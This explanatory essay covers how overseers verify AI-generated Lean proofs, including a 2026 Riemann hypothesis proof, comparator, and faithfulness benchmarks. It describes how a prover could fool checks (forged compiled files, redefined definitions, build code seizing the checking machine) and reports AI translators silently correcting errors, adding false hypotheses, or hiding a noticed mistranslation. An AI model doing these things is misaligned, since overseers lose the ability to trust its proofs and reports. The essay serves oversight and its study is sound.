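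Another method is to have several people or models formalise the same claim and then prove the versions equivalent. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) applied this to university-level theorems, pairing 40 formal statements that an expert had confirmed with other versions that two AI judges had accepted. For each pair, a program searched for Lean proofs that each version implies the other. Any two provable statements imply each other, since one can ignore the first and prove the second. The program therefore had to find each proof within a limited search, and the proof had to use the statement it started from. It certified 113 of the 183 pairs. The other 70 remain unresolved, because a failed search doesn't show that two statements differ. Two equivalent versions could also both be wrong, for example if both allow v = 0.

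Better translators leave fewer errors to find. When an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 theorems, Lean accepted 87.2% of its statements as well-formed, but only 57.7% also satisfied the two AI judges, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tested in October 2026, did much better. One of the judges rejected 54 of their statements, but a closer review found real translation errors in only four. AI models, including Opus 5.5, did that review, and they didn't check the statements that the judge had accepted.

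None of these methods guarantees that the formal statement matches the intended claim, because a person still has to judge what the formal statement means, and people get this wrong too. Lean checks showed that a majority of Zhang and colleagues' human reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful statements. One was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b. Another statement was that if a non-empty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. This is false in Lean because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness, and the two AI judges gave it 6 and 10.

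## Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

After settling on a statement, an overseer decides how thoroughly to check the proof. Lean's manual describes four increasingly strict checks. In November 2026 mathematicians used all four on a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### The ladder of checks

| Check | What it catches | What it still assumes |
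|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem, or an honest bug in a tactic | The authors of all imported code were honest, finished their proofs and used no false axioms |
| List of axioms | Unfinished proofs in anything the theorem depends on, extra axioms, native evaluation | The authors of the imported code were honest |
| Replay through the kernel | Theorems that entered the file without passing the kernel, through a bug or a simple trick | Nobody forged the compiled files, took over the computer or changed what the statement's notation means |
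| Comparator with several kernels | Deliberately misleading proofs, and any kernel bug that the other kernels don't share | The overseer's statement is right, the logic is sound, and comparator and its sandbox work |

All four checks assume that the formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. For everyday work, the ticks are enough, and building a file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance.

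The ticks and the list of axioms come from the program that built the file, so code that runs during the build can interfere with them. A replay sends every definition and theorem in the compiled files through the kernel again, so it catches any theorem that such code got past the kernel the first time. But by then the prover's code has already run on the overseer's computer. A determined attacker could have used it to take over the machine, in which case no later check run there could be trusted.

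High-risk cases therefore call for comparator. The manual's examples include competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI.

### Comparator step by step

Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation on Lean's package index, describes the procedure:

1. The overseer writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. It may import only files that the overseer trusts, such as Mathlib. A separate settings file lists the theorems to check and the axioms the prover may use.
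2. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
3. It does the same with the prover's file. The prover's code can run during this build, but the sandbox restricts where it can write.
4. It compares the two exports. The statement of each theorem, and every definition the statement depends on, must be the same in both. A prover who has quietly redefined subtraction fails here.
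5. It works out which axioms the proofs use and rejects any that the overseer didn't permit.
6. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel and any other kernels the overseer has chosen.

Comparator works from exports because Lean loads compiled files straight into memory, where a forged file could corrupt the checker itself.

The overseer can still spoil the procedure by an ordinary mistake, such as compiling the prover's file first to see whether it works. Code in that file could then rewrite the challenge, and comparator would check the wrong statement.

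An overseer might also leave a definition for the prover to fill in. Suppose an overseer who doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true asks for a statement P and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The overseer expects P to be "true" or "false". But the prover can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept it, so someone has to read any definition the prover supplies.

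### The proof and Buzzard's four questions

The Riemann zeta function, written ζ, takes a complex number and returns another. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The zeros of ζ, the inputs at which it equals 0, contain a lot of information about how the primes are spread out. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find, and mathematicians call them trivial. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2. The conjecture implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value, and thousands of published results assume it.

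On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof made with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with no paper. The files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose version drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

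The archive ends with five theorems. Two are versions of the Riemann hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions similar to ζ that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Alpöge called this extension the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a name mathematicians often use for a claim about much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

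In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Buzzard noted that for many of the papers OpenAI had released in October, nobody had yet answered all four. Volunteers answered them for Alpöge's proof within days.

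### Whether the statement is the Riemann hypothesis

Buzzard illustrates this question with a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows the numbers to be 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, but Lean accepts the definition because it is well formed.

A mathematician who reads Lean can spot that mistake at once, but other statements are much harder to read. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on over 10,000 lines of code that aren't in Mathlib. A system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully.

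The Riemann hypothesis was much easier because Mathlib already contained it. Mathlib's definition is equivalent to this:

`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2`

In words, any s where ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, apart from 1 and the trivial zeros, which are the negative even numbers.

The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere. In the version that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, the arbitrary value at 1 is about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which tests each condition by removing it, recounts that Loeffler's first formal statement lacked this one until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The condition makes no difference because the value isn't 0, but if it had been 0, the statement without the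 condition would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Mathlib's definition of ζ has to be right too. One reason to trust it is that Loeffler and Stoll used the same family of functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes in sequences like the one above. That proof would probably have failed if the definition were badly wrong.

An overseer can also avoid ζ altogether by using Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but takes no complex analysis to understand. The inequality is that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where the constant γ is about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers derived this inequality by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean formalisation, and that the result passed a full comparator run.

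The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release, so they hadn't had the same scrutiny. Artificial Wasteland found that small details matter in two of them, which cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some Dirichlet L-functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0, so writing "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" would have made both statements false.

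By Artificial Wasteland's count, all the statements take up nineteen lines, including the line that imports Mathlib, or about one line for every 900,000 lines of proof. Checking the underlying definitions requires more reading, but other mathematicians had been using and reviewing those for years. The joint statement of the Lean and Mathlib communities says that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the main definition. This reading supports the fourth premise, that the statement is as intended.

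### Whether the code compiles

Compiling such a large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first tried to compile it on his own machine, in a sandbox because unknown code could in principle delete all his files. The machine quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard refused to comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

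Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a running record of the checks on the Riemann proof, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files that the proof used with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. This comparison guarded against a doctored Mathlib that changed the definition of the zeta function to make the hypothesis easier to prove.

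According to the next day's joint statement, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. By 22 November, a sandboxed build with no network access had produced that export too. This makes it very unlikely that code in the archive had tampered with one person's build. Together these results support the first premise, that the checkers checked the right file.

### Whether the code proves that statement

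A theorem named `riemannHypothesis` might not prove Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, because a file can change what names and symbols mean. So members of the Lean community wrote a challenge file that contained the five statements and imported only Mathlib.

Comparator and a separate tool in con-leche both found that Alpöge's theorems matched the challenge. Con-leche's comparison covered the 51,692 definitions and other items on which the challenge's nineteen lines depend. Nobody had to read them all to make sure none had been swapped for something else, because the tools compared them with Mathlib's own.

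Sutherland's list of axioms contained only the standard three. This supports the third premise, that the logic and axioms are sound, because it rules out a false axiom added by the prover. It also rules out unfinished proofs and native evaluation.

### Whether a kernel bug let it through

After the summer's soundness bugs, people had good reason to ask this. Maier notes that some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual checks and rely on the kernel alone. This is legitimate and can save time in a huge proof, but the false Collatz proof had bypassed the same checks.

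By 22:05 UTC on 20 November, Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | About 18:17 |
| Nanoda | Exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| Con-leche | Exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | About 21:55 |
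| Lean's kernel and its hardened version | Exported proof | Still running | – |

The replay through Lean's kernel supports the first premise, because it shows that no theorem bypassed the kernel. The other kernels support the second premise, that the checker is correct. Con-leche also supports the third, because its own proof covers Lean's logic.

Lean4lean could not finish checking five files until Sutherland raised its limit on the number of steps. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof because it used a kind of type definition that they didn't support, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche that did. No checker rejected the proof, and con-ron had accepted it by the morning of 22 November.

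The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. This appears to have been slightly premature. According to Maier, the official kernel and comparator's final stage were still checking the export the next morning, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for comparator. Little checking remained, because the official kernel had already accepted the compiled files and several other kernels had accepted the export. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

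### How the remaining checks ended

Five days after the release, while the runs were still unfinished, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a shorter version of Alpöge's proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also published a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already checked the original with Lean's kernel and nanoda. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that comparator's strictest mode accepted the 76,000-line edition on 26 November after five hours. The five theorems matched the challenge, and all six kernels accepted the proof: Lean's own, its hardened version, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein had to run comparator without its sandbox, which the university's computers don't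 allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs on two machines gave the same result.

Rubinstein's page doesn't report a final comparator result for the original 17 million lines. That result now matters only for whether the original file is valid in every respect. One valid proof is enough to show that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the shorter proof has passed every check on the ladder.

The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. The five statements read the same in both, but Sutherland found differences in some lower-level definitions. Artificial Wasteland quotes his warning that nobody had formally checked that the versions are equivalent. Its own tests of the statements passed with both versions, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent.

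### What an overseer still has to assume

The fifth premise, which is about the world, doesn't apply to pure mathematics. The fourth depends on people having read a few lines correctly. The first two now depend on several unrelated programs not all having failed in the same way.

The third premise holds here if Lean's logic is consistent, although consistency isn't enough for every theorem. Suppose Lean proved Robin's inequality and the inequality were false. Some whole number would then violate it, and a long enough calculation would show this. Lean could check that calculation, so it would prove both the inequality and its negation. This can't happen if Lean is consistent, so the inequality must be true, and so must the Riemann hypothesis. One can also state the hypothesis in second-order arithmetic, so the theorem of Bresolin and Mamino implies that set theory with inaccessible cardinals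 can prove it too, subject to the earlier caveat about Lean 4's additions.

An overseer who distrusts Claude has the more practical worry that an AI system trying to get a false proof accepted could, in principle, interfere at every point where it was involved. Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks.

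The best protection is that anyone can repeat the check with other tools. Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and a digital fingerprint of each file, so people can confirm that they are checking the same files. The export is about 62 gigabytes, and a full comparator run needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, but con-leche can check the export in under four minutes on a large machine. Someone who would rather not rely on a checker that Claude wrote can use nanoda, which takes about half an hour.

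A prose proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared on the same day, as Torres (2026) describes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, Vakil reported that readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. AI can evidently help readers find errors in a long prose proof quickly, but if they had found none, mathematicians would still have had to read all 940 pages to be confident in it.

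## Whether a formal proof matches the written argument

Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a prose version, so nobody could mistake the Lean check for a check of a written argument. More often, a paper is released with Lean files, and people describe the paper as "checked in Lean". That phrase can mean that the theorem is true or that the paper's argument is correct. Given the five premises, a Lean check supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if the Lean proof follows the paper's argument, which Lean doesn't require.

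An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the difference. It matters to anyone who uses the paper itself, for instance by borrowing one of its lemmas, adapting its method or teaching from it. For them, the Lean proof also has to be faithful to the written argument, meaning that its steps match those of the prose proof. (Whether either version reflects how a model found the proof is a separate question.)

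### Proof irrelevance

Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. By contrast, the kernel must distinguish the natural numbers 5 and 7, because later results may depend on which one is used. Later results that use a theorem depend only on its statement being true, so they would remain valid if its million-line proof were replaced with a short one. Even without proof irrelevance, the kernel would accept any valid proof of the statement, and the paper is not part of its input.

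*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives two small examples of what can go wrong. In each, a user gave GPT-6 Astra a theorem with a prose proof and asked it to write that same argument in Lean.

The first theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The prose proof relies on factorising the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. Both steps are wrong. The product expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original polynomial equals 1. The factor x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

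The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square can't be negative, and neither can x + 1 when x is at least −1. The model found this factorisation and used it in a Lean proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who read only the prose and heard that the proof had passed Lean would believe the false factorisation in the prose.

In the second example the prose proof is correct. The theorem is about a symmetric matrix A of real numbers, one whose entry in row i and column j, written aᵢⱼ, always equals aⱼᵢ. It states that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The two proofs go as follows:

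- The prose proof changes coordinates so that A has numbers λ₁, …, λₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This doesn't change the trace of A², which is now λ₁² + … + λₙ², a sum of squares.
- The Lean proof keeps the original coordinates. The trace of A² is the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ. By symmetry each product is aᵢⱼ², so this is also a sum of squares.

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first method gives 9 + 1 = 10. The second gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments work, but Lean checked only the second. If the written argument had contained a mistake about changing coordinates, the Lean proof would still have passed.

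### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, a question that became one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled it. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and reaches arbitrarily high velocities in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, formalising and verifying the argument took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

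That confidence is reasonable for the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues asked whether it should extend to the paper. They compared parts of the paper with the Lean files, using GPT-6 Astra to help look for discrepancies, and describe two in detail.

The first is in a lemma about an equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known smooth function on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined), and N measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the solution φ, written N⁻¹F, can be. Let ‖G‖ᵣ stand for the largest value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r. In the same notation, the two versions are:

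- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The paper's estimate uses m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the solution, while the Lean estimate uses m + 5. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker and doesn't establish the paper's.

The difference comes from how each proof shows that an infinite series converges. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made of two whole numbers. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|ʳ. Solving the equation can multiply that by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. With r = m + 4, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³. Roughly R frequencies have size near R, so the total is about the sum of R × 1/R³ = 1/R² over R = 1, 2, 3, …, which is finite. The Lean proof instead applies a general result that needs the terms to shrink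 like 1/|k|⁴, so it requires one more bounded derivative of F.

So the paper's count seems to be right, assuming its bound on how much solving the equation can enlarge a wave is correct. The Lean proof still works with the extra derivative, because F has derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who needed the four-derivative version for another problem would have to check the paper's argument, because the Lean estimate isn't strong enough.

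The second, more substantial discrepancy is in the proof that a certain solution is unique. The paper bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure by citing a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a special case of that theorem, which is much easier to prove, together with a different inequality, and its bound has an additional term. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are hard to compare and that the paper's bound can't be recovered from Lean's.

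They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and conclude only that the prose proof needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Their evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't show how much of the paper differs from the Lean version, since they examined only two estimates closely in a long proof. In *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI describes its Lean files as formalisations of the "results" in the papers, which is a weaker claim than a line-by-line translation.

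A reader who wants more assurance about such a paper could start by comparing its lemmas with those in the Lean proof. A lemma with the same statement in both is true, even if the paper's proof of it is flawed. Referees could then concentrate on the lemmas that Lean hasn't confirmed, including the two above.

### Why translations drift

Bastounis and colleagues attribute the drift to how AI systems write formal proofs. The system starts with a formal statement and a prose proof, writes a Lean proof, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean's acceptance doesn't depend on whether the Lean proof still follows the reasoning in the prose. If the prose contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

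A model could translate the finished Lean proof back into prose for comparison with the original argument, but someone would still have to check that the new prose matches the Lean proof.

They also argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists, but if every natural number gives an equation with a solution, then n doesn't exist, r is undefined, and the remark doesn't refer to any number.

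If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n, so the textbook's n doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives n = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts the theorem, even though the textbook's definition is meaningless.

A translator that refused exactly when it should would have to determine, for any polynomial, whether such an n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this when the polynomial has nine or more variables besides n. The task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. More complicated definitions can make it harder still, without limit.

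This theorem is correct, but it applies to a translator that must give a definite answer for every text, and it has little bearing on practice. Human translators can't solve the problem either, and a translator that may answer "I don't know" avoids it. Lean's library also lets a translator define the smallest number with a given property in a way that requires a proof that such a number exists. The translator then doesn't have to know whether n exists, because the missing proof will show up as a gap. The incentive to produce anything that Lean accepts is a much more ordinary problem and probably a more important one.

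### Matching a proof sentence by sentence

In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to make it possible to check whether a formal proof matches the written argument. Their system, Pistis, translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean.

The sixth proposition of Book I of Euclid's *Elements* illustrates the problem. It states that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then the sides AB and AC are equal. Euclid argues by contradiction. If the sides are unequal, one is longer, say AB. He cuts off a piece DB of AB equal to AC. The triangles DBC and ACB then have two pairs of equal sides, with equal angles between them, so by an earlier proposition the triangles are equal. But DBC is only part of ACB, which is absurd.

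A much shorter Lean proof shows that the triangle, flipped over, fits on top of itself. Lean accepts this proof too, although it uses none of Euclid's steps. An earlier project, LeanEuclid, followed the outline of Euclid's proof but left several of his sentences to an automated tactic, which could prove them by different steps.

Pistis requires a formal proof to meet five conditions, in addition to being valid:

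| Condition | What it requires | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pieces into which the system cuts the prose add up to the whole proof, in order | A script |
| Atomicity | Each piece makes exactly one assertion | A human expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean versions of each piece's assertion and assumptions mean the same as the prose | A human expert |
| Order | The assertions appear in the same order in Lean | A script |
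| Citation | Each proposition that a sentence cites appears in the Lean proof before that sentence's step | A script |

The work has two stages. First, an AI model splits the prose into assertions and writes each one as a Lean statement, with `sorry` in place of its proof. An expert sends the translation back for correction until it is right. In the second stage, the model fills in the proofs one at a time, and software stops it from changing the structure that the expert approved.

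Mao and colleagues used this method on 92 propositions from the first three books, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. They asked 14 people who knew Lean and geometry to compare a sample of the Book I proofs with LeanEuclid's, without knowing which was which. The reviewers thought Pistis represented the textbook better in 73.2% of comparisons. Pistis also completed all 15 test propositions, while the same model without the system's tools completed six within a limit of 12 hours per attempt.

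The translation also uncovered at least 52 gaps in the source. In 33 of them, a sentence relied on an assumption that automated tactics couldn't derive from what came before. Two were wrong citations. In one, the English edition cites the proposition on halving an angle where the proof halves a line. The remaining 17 were of other kinds. Not all of these gaps are errors, and Mao and colleagues admit that it is subjective how big an omission must be to count as a gap. Pistis can also refute a bad proof. It proved in Lean that a certain angle wasn't a right angle, contradicting a step in an AI-written proof of another proposition.

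Mao and colleagues concede that a perfect match is impossible. Prose leaves out steps that a formal proof must contain, so Lean would reject a proof that mirrored the prose exactly. Even in Euclid's short argument, "Let AB be greater" covers only half the cases, and the Lean proof has to add that the other half follows by symmetry. Faithfulness to the written argument is therefore a matter of degree. The five conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, because they can't capture everything the author had in mind.

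The third condition is the hardest to automate, since checking it means judging whether a formal statement has the same meaning as a written sentence. The specification gap now arises for every sentence instead of once for the theorem. Each judgement is smaller and easier, but somebody has to make all of them. Euclid is also a favourable case, because the proofs are short and logicians designed a formal system specifically to model them. The Navier–Stokes paper would take far more work.

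### Checking single steps

An overseer can check whether a prose proof is sound by translating its steps separately and having Lean check each one, and so may not need a formal version of the whole proof. This works only if the translator keeps any mistakes, because repairing a wrong step would hide the error from the overseer.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested in *FaithformBench* whether AI translators keep the errors in a written argument. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had judged free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 make a subtly false copy of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an AI prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the step's meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

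Some corrections were simple, as when a step claimed that 2 × 54 = 118 and one system wrote the correct product, 108, in Lean. Others were harder to spot. In one problem, a real number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45, but the altered step gave 51. A system called Kimina translated this with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis is contradictory and the false conclusion follows from it. Claude Opus 4.7 was once given a false equation to translate and added it as a hypothesis, which made the conclusion trivial to prove.

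All four systems trained specifically for translation into Lean often corrected mistakes silently. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, did this more than the other three on the three harder sets of problems. This may be a side effect of training that rewards correct Lean. The four general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it less, but they had explicit instructions not to correct mistakes, which could account for some of the difference.

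The test can catch an unfaithful translator, but passing it doesn't prove that a translator is faithful. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could get a perfect score by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built a system that tries to find the first wrong step in a prose proof while guarding against bad translations. It works roughly like this:

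1. A model splits the proof into small moves and records what each one assumes and what it is trying to establish.
2. It scores how suspicious each move looks, then selects the earliest suspicious one and a few moves before it.
3. It writes down what must be true for each selected move to be valid, and translates this into Lean.
4. A model compares the translation with the original. If they differ too much, the system revises the translation or discards it.
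5. The system tries to prove the statement or its negation in Lean. A failed search counts as inconclusive, not as evidence of an error.
6. It combines the results and names the first wrong step, or reports that the proof is correct.

Small steps matter because a strong prover can skip over a mistake in the written proof. If that proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step was valid.

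One of the caught errors is in a proof about writing X² + 7 as a sum of squares of polynomials. The proof includes the claim that the squares of X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1 add up to X² + 7. At X = 1, X² + 7 is 8, but the squares add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Lean verified that the claim was false.

On 350 olympiad problems, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict, including the position of the first error, in 81.43% of cases. GPT-5.4 scored 72.29% when it read the proof and answered without Lean. On 200 university-level problems, the scores were 84.5% and 75.0%. When Wang and colleagues loosened the comparison in step 4, FaithSieve's olympiad score fell to 70.86%, slightly below the model's score without Lean.

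That comparison is still far from reliable. Human experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements and judged 20 unfaithful, and the system had accepted 13 of those 20. The method also uses about 137 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as asking GPT-5.4 directly. In a separate test with a smaller model, using a similar number of tokens to read the proof repeatedly didn't produce the same improvement.

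FaithSieve judged whole proofs better than GPT-5.4 alone because it wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Among the 153 correct olympiad proofs, it rejected 14, while GPT-5.4 alone rejected 33. Each accepted 8 of the 197 flawed olympiad proofs. On the university problems, FaithSieve accepted 6 of the 70 flawed proofs and GPT-5.4 alone accepted 4. The Lean checks would not have helped an overseer avoid accepting flawed proofs in either test, but they would have saved time spent on correct proofs that GPT-5.4 alone had wrongly rejected.

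## What a valid proof tells an overseer about the model

A proof that has passed every check is excellent evidence about the theorem but very weak evidence about the AI model that produced it. Correct proofs are often better evidence about people. A colleague who keeps producing them has usually understood them, and we are right to take that colleague's other mathematical opinions seriously.

### From the proof to the theorem

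An overseer can use the theorem without trusting the model because none of the five premises is about the model. The argument for believing an ordinary answer needs an extra premise, such as "this model is usually right about questions like this one".

The argument works only if the overseer's evidence for the premises comes from a source other than the model. Someone who can't read Lean might ask the same model whether the formal statement matches the question. The fourth premise, that the statement is as intended, then rests on the model's word. The same problem arises if the overseer relies on the model to run comparator and report that everything passed.

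An overseer who accepts a machine-checked proof may still rely on authority, but that authority is the checker rather than the prover, and an overseer who doubts one checker can run several. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman admits to believing theorems verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The phrase fairly describes most people's acceptance of Lean results, since few of them run the check. By a strict standard, Friedman doesn't know that OpenAI's October results are true without having studied them, but anyone who applied that standard would also have to give up most of the refereed theorems that mathematicians use every day.

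### From the proof to the model

The argument for trusting the model needs more:

1. The model delivered a valid proof.
2. Every step of a valid proof is sound.
3. The steps of the proof are the steps of the model's own reasoning.
4. So the model reasoned soundly.
5. A model that reasons soundly about one theorem is reliable and honest about other things.
6. Therefore the overseer can rely on the model's other answers.

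Lines 1 and 2 are fine. Line 3 is often false, and nothing in the proof supports line 5.

A finished proof may not show how the model found it. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes Lean proofs with an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The service's operators run the model themselves, so they could record everything it wrote, whereas companies that sell access to closed models return at most a summary of the reasoning. The service proved 83.4% of 2,012 benchmark entries on the first attempt and 94.2% (1,896) after restarts. Of 24 olympiad-level problems, the first recorded run proved only 5, and later runs brought the total to 22. A restarted run begins a new conversation from the saved file and some notes, so the conversation that finishes a proof may not contain the reasoning behind its first half. An agent can also start up to eight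 helpers and merge parts of their files into its own.

Within a run, the agent tries steps in Lean and keeps the ones that work. In an example from Ganguly and colleagues, the agent tests several tactics on the goal `q ∧ p`, which is also the conclusion of `swap`, and writes only the successful branch to the file. A quarter of all turns contained calls to tools such as Lean and no written reasoning. Comparator receives only the submitted file, so this history doesn't affect its verdict.

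People and models can also rewrite a proof after finding it. The three Lean versions of the Riemann proof differ greatly in length, so they can't all record how Claude and Alpöge found the argument, and probably none of them does. Outsiders' knowledge of the discovery comes from Alpöge's four-page note, which, according to Maier, gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November and credits Claude with the decisive idea.

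A proof can also differ from the model's deliberation in a more worrying way, by omitting a problem the model noticed. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated a premise, and its chain of thought showed it had noticed that the theorem would become trivial. Nobody could have learned from the Lean file that the model had noticed this.

Even if line 3 held, and a model's proof recorded its reasoning exactly, line 5 would still generalise from work that a machine checks to work that nobody checks. OpenAI's October release shows how this can go wrong. Buzzard recounts on Xena that about 45% of the release's 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the roughly 400 others because of a sign error. That is a small fraction, though mathematicians have hardly had time to read the rest. An overseer who had accepted the unchecked papers because the others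 had been checked would have accepted all three.

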